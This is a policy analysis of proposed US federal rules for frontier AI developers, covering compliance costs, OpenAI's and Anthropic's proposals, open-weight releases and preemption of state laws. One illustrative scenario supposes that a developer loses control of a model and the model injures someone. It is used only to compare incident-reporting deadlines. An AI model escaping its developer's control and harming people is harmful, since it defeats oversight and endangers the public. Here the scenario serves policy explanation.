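A cost that is the same for every company hurts small ones more, and a large developer might support expensive rules for that reason. There is some evidence of this effect from privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used. In the week after Europe's main privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU, and they were more likely to drop small ones. The supplier market became 17% more concentrated, though most of the overall effect had faded by the end of 2018.

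The comparison with frontier AI is loose, because reaching the frontier takes a lot of money even without regulation. At the illustrative chip price of $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, and a start-up that can afford this can also afford a transparency report. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties start only when a developer has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over 36 months, so a company with ten employees is very unlikely to face them.

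The companies most at risk from compliance costs are those trying to catch up with the leaders. The Institute for Security and Technology compares audits and pre-release evaluations to a "tollbooth" that a start-up reaches as it tries to enter the frontier tier. The burden would be smaller if the government ran the evaluations itself, because taxpayers would then bear most of the cost. The Institute thinks this could be practical because there are only about five frontier laboratories to assess.

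Anthropic mentions another option, a common industry fund to pay evaluators. The fund is meant to keep evaluators independent, but it could also help new entrants if developers contributed in proportion to their AI spending. A company with 1% of the industry's AI spending would then pay $500,000 toward a $50 million fund.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI asks Congress to require developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo annual audits, report incidents and protect unreleased weights. The most capable models would also have to undergo a CAISI evaluation before release, once CAISI had enough staff. CAISI could recommend fixes but not block a model, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

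OpenAI's blueprint asks for weak enforcement, which would be odd if the company mainly wanted rules that smaller rivals couldn't afford. The blueprint looks more like an attempt to get predictable rules that wouldn't stop OpenAI's own releases. It also says that a safety framework shouldn't lock "today's industry structure into law," but, as the Institute points out, it doesn't specify the thresholds that would prevent this.

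Two of OpenAI's other requests could still favor incumbents. Under the first, federal agencies would stop using frontier systems that hadn't gone through a recognized safety evaluation, so a new company could lose government customers while it waited for one. Under the second, CAISI would work with frontier developers on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, which could give those developers influence over the measurements. The Institute considers this influence more durable than influence over the statute, because the measurements would determine what counts as dangerous. CAISI could reduce it by publishing its methods and asking outsiders to check them.

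Anthropic's framework is tougher on developers. It would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual threshold, if the developer also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would give the government some way to block dangerous models, possibly through an agency that could sue to stop a release.

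The two financial tests would exclude different companies. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year and earned nothing would fall outside the FRONTIER Act's large tier, but Anthropic's rules would cover it based on spending alone. A company that spent $900 million a year and earned $400 million would fall outside Anthropic's rules, but it would be in the FRONTIER Act's large tier if it had trained a frontier model.

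Anthropic's proposal would exempt most start-ups, so it is poor evidence of a plan to drive them out of business. It could still hurt a mid-sized rival that had just passed the threshold for coverage. Anthropic may also expect to handle strict rules better than its competitors, since it has built its reputation on safety. Nobody can prove a motive from a policy document, and a rule that burdens new entrants does so whether or not its supporters are sincere.

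### Open-weight models

Open-weight developers need separate rules, because an emergency order can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The duties that apply after release would also cost these developers very little. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that incident reporting depends on the developer being able to monitor how people use its model, which it can't do once they run the weights themselves. A company that sells access has to pay people to look for misuse and report serious incidents. If it published the weights instead, it would see and report fewer incidents, so it would spend less on compliance even though the release would be harder to reverse.

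The FRONTIER Act's financial thresholds make this worse. A nonprofit with almost no revenue that trained a model with 2×10^26 operations would be in the Act's lowest tier, so it could publish the weights without ever testing whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

Congress should require a test for dangerous abilities before anyone publishes the weights of a frontier model, whatever the developer's revenue. Testers should remove the safeguards first, since users can do the same. CAISI could run the test for free, so that the rule didn't drive small developers to keep their models closed. Developers could also sell access for a couple of months before publishing the weights, so that outsiders had time to find problems while the developer could still switch the model off.

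These precautions would cost money, and if they discouraged open releases, researchers and small companies would have fewer open-weight models to study and modify without anyone's permission. They would protect people for only a few months if another open-weight model soon gained the same abilities, but those months would give hospitals and software maintainers time to prepare.

### One incident under three state laws

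California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only Illinois requires outside audits. According to CSIS, California and New York legislators considered a similar requirement but dropped it.

Suppose Alder loses control of a model and the model injures someone. Alder discovers this on 1 June, when nobody is in further danger. The table uses the state deadlines that FPF gives.

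| Rules that apply | Reports Alder owes |
|---|---|
| The three state laws, once all are in effect | New York and Illinois by 4 June, California by 16 June |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI by 16 June |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Under Secretary of Commerce by 4 June |
| Trahan's revision | A federal report, deadline not yet in bill text, plus reports under any stricter state law |

The state laws add little work here. Alder could write one report by 4 June and send it to three offices, perhaps with a different form for each. If a thief copied Alder's weights without hurting anyone, probably only the federal texts would require a report, because FPF says the state laws cover such a theft only if it causes actual harm.

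### Three ways to override state law

The Great American AI Act draft would ban state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against fraud, and regulate what companies do with a model after deployment. In a document released with the draft, Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized," according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). California's AB 2013, which makes developers summarize their training data, would also fall. (The Washington Examiner reported that the draft wouldn't override the Illinois law, but that conflicts with the sponsors' own explanation.)

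The ban might reach much further. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that courts often judge a state law by its effect rather than its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected a California law against selling certain pork because it effectively told slaughterhouses how to operate, which only federal law could do. Similarly, if a state required chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court might treat the requirement as regulating development.

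The FRONTIER Act is much narrower. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the section preserves generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing rules.

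The word "new" is ambiguous. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at statutes like the three frontier laws, but a state could argue that a law it has already enacted isn't new. A developer might answer that "new" means anything beyond the federal duties. The sponsors should name the laws they want to displace.

Trahan's November summary replaces this ban with "floor preemption." According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), state laws more protective than the bill would remain in force and weaker ones would be preempted. But a state law could be stricter than the July text on timing and weaker on coverage, for example if it required reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injured someone. A court could compare the laws as a whole or requirement by requirement, and the bill should specify which. Comparing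 each requirement would be clearer, because Alder would follow the strictest version of each.

### The case for one national rule

The usual argument for preempting state laws is about duplication. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the June draft, said the country shouldn't fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws," according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. So far, few state laws cover frontier developers, and OpenAI itself describes them as harmonized, which weakens its case for replacing them urgently. But legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have their own bills, and future laws could conflict more.

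The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that frontier development is suited to a uniform federal rule because it affects national security, while states have traditionally dealt with harm to consumers. It concedes that the boundary between the two is hard to draw, since companies keep changing their models after deployment.

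Bullock, who works on AI risk at the Institute for Law & AI, gives a better reason for federal action. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and to follow accepted standards, but its law gives no agency express power to define either. Auditors will compete for developers' business, so they could end up competing to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department could write detailed rules and take away a bad auditor's license. California's law has a similar weakness, because xAI can comply by publishing a very basic framework, and the state can't realistically demand more.

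He therefore calls the Great American AI Act draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet, but concludes that it would do more harm than good if Congress passed it unchanged. His main worry is losing the laws that states would otherwise enact from 2027 to 2029, when models will be more capable and the risks may be harder to deny. Congress passes AI laws so rarely that a decent compromise from 2026 could stay in force long after it became inadequate.

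The three-year limit partly addresses this, because states could regulate model development again once the ban ended. But three years is a long time in AI, and a later Congress could extend the ban.

Bullock objected to the June draft, but he said that replacing state rules on frontier safety with federal rules on the same subjects would be a reasonable compromise. The later FRONTIER Act comes much closer to that compromise, so his objection is weaker against it. The bill would still stop states from strengthening audit or incident-reporting requirements if the federal requirements turned out to be weak.

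### Why states and unions object

States have passed frontier AI laws, but Congress has passed none. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, wants Congress to set a strong federal minimum and let states go further. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement that the June draft would turn a minimum standard into a "federal ceiling."

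Union leaders were harsher. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, rejected any attempt to stop states from protecting working people. The presidents of the American Federation of Teachers and the Association of Flight Attendants gave the draft a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the industry. The unions had reason to worry, because Bullock expects the draft to displace some California privacy rules on automated decisions, even though its ban is limited to model development. The FRONTIER Act preserves rules for employers that use AI, which addresses much of the unions' objection.

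The opposition also includes conservatives such as Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who called federal preemption a "non-starter." *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two tech trade groups, BSA and ITI, among the draft's supporters, and reports that the co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said the draft couldn't serve as a basis for productive dialogue.

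The National Governors Association has offered a possible compromise. On 22 November it called for the federal government to handle risks of national and international scope while states protect consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Catastrophic risk would fall to the federal government under that division, so many governors might accept a law like the FRONTIER Act if its exceptions were clear. Anthropic would also accept narrow preemption, but only if the federal rules were at least as strong as those it proposes.

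The administration has meanwhile tried to limit state laws without Congress. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

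Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the FRONTIER Act would override state laws immediately, while a market of federal auditors would take years to develop. The federal duty to write a risk framework would not begin until a year after enactment. If the bill displaced California's law, large developers could spend that year with no legal duty to follow any framework.

Congress could prevent this by displacing each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect. Federal incident reports could replace state ones within months, while Illinois would keep its audits until licensed auditors were ready to take over. Developers would have to follow state rules a little longer, but they already have to prepare for them. The state laws would remain in force if the federal office never opened.
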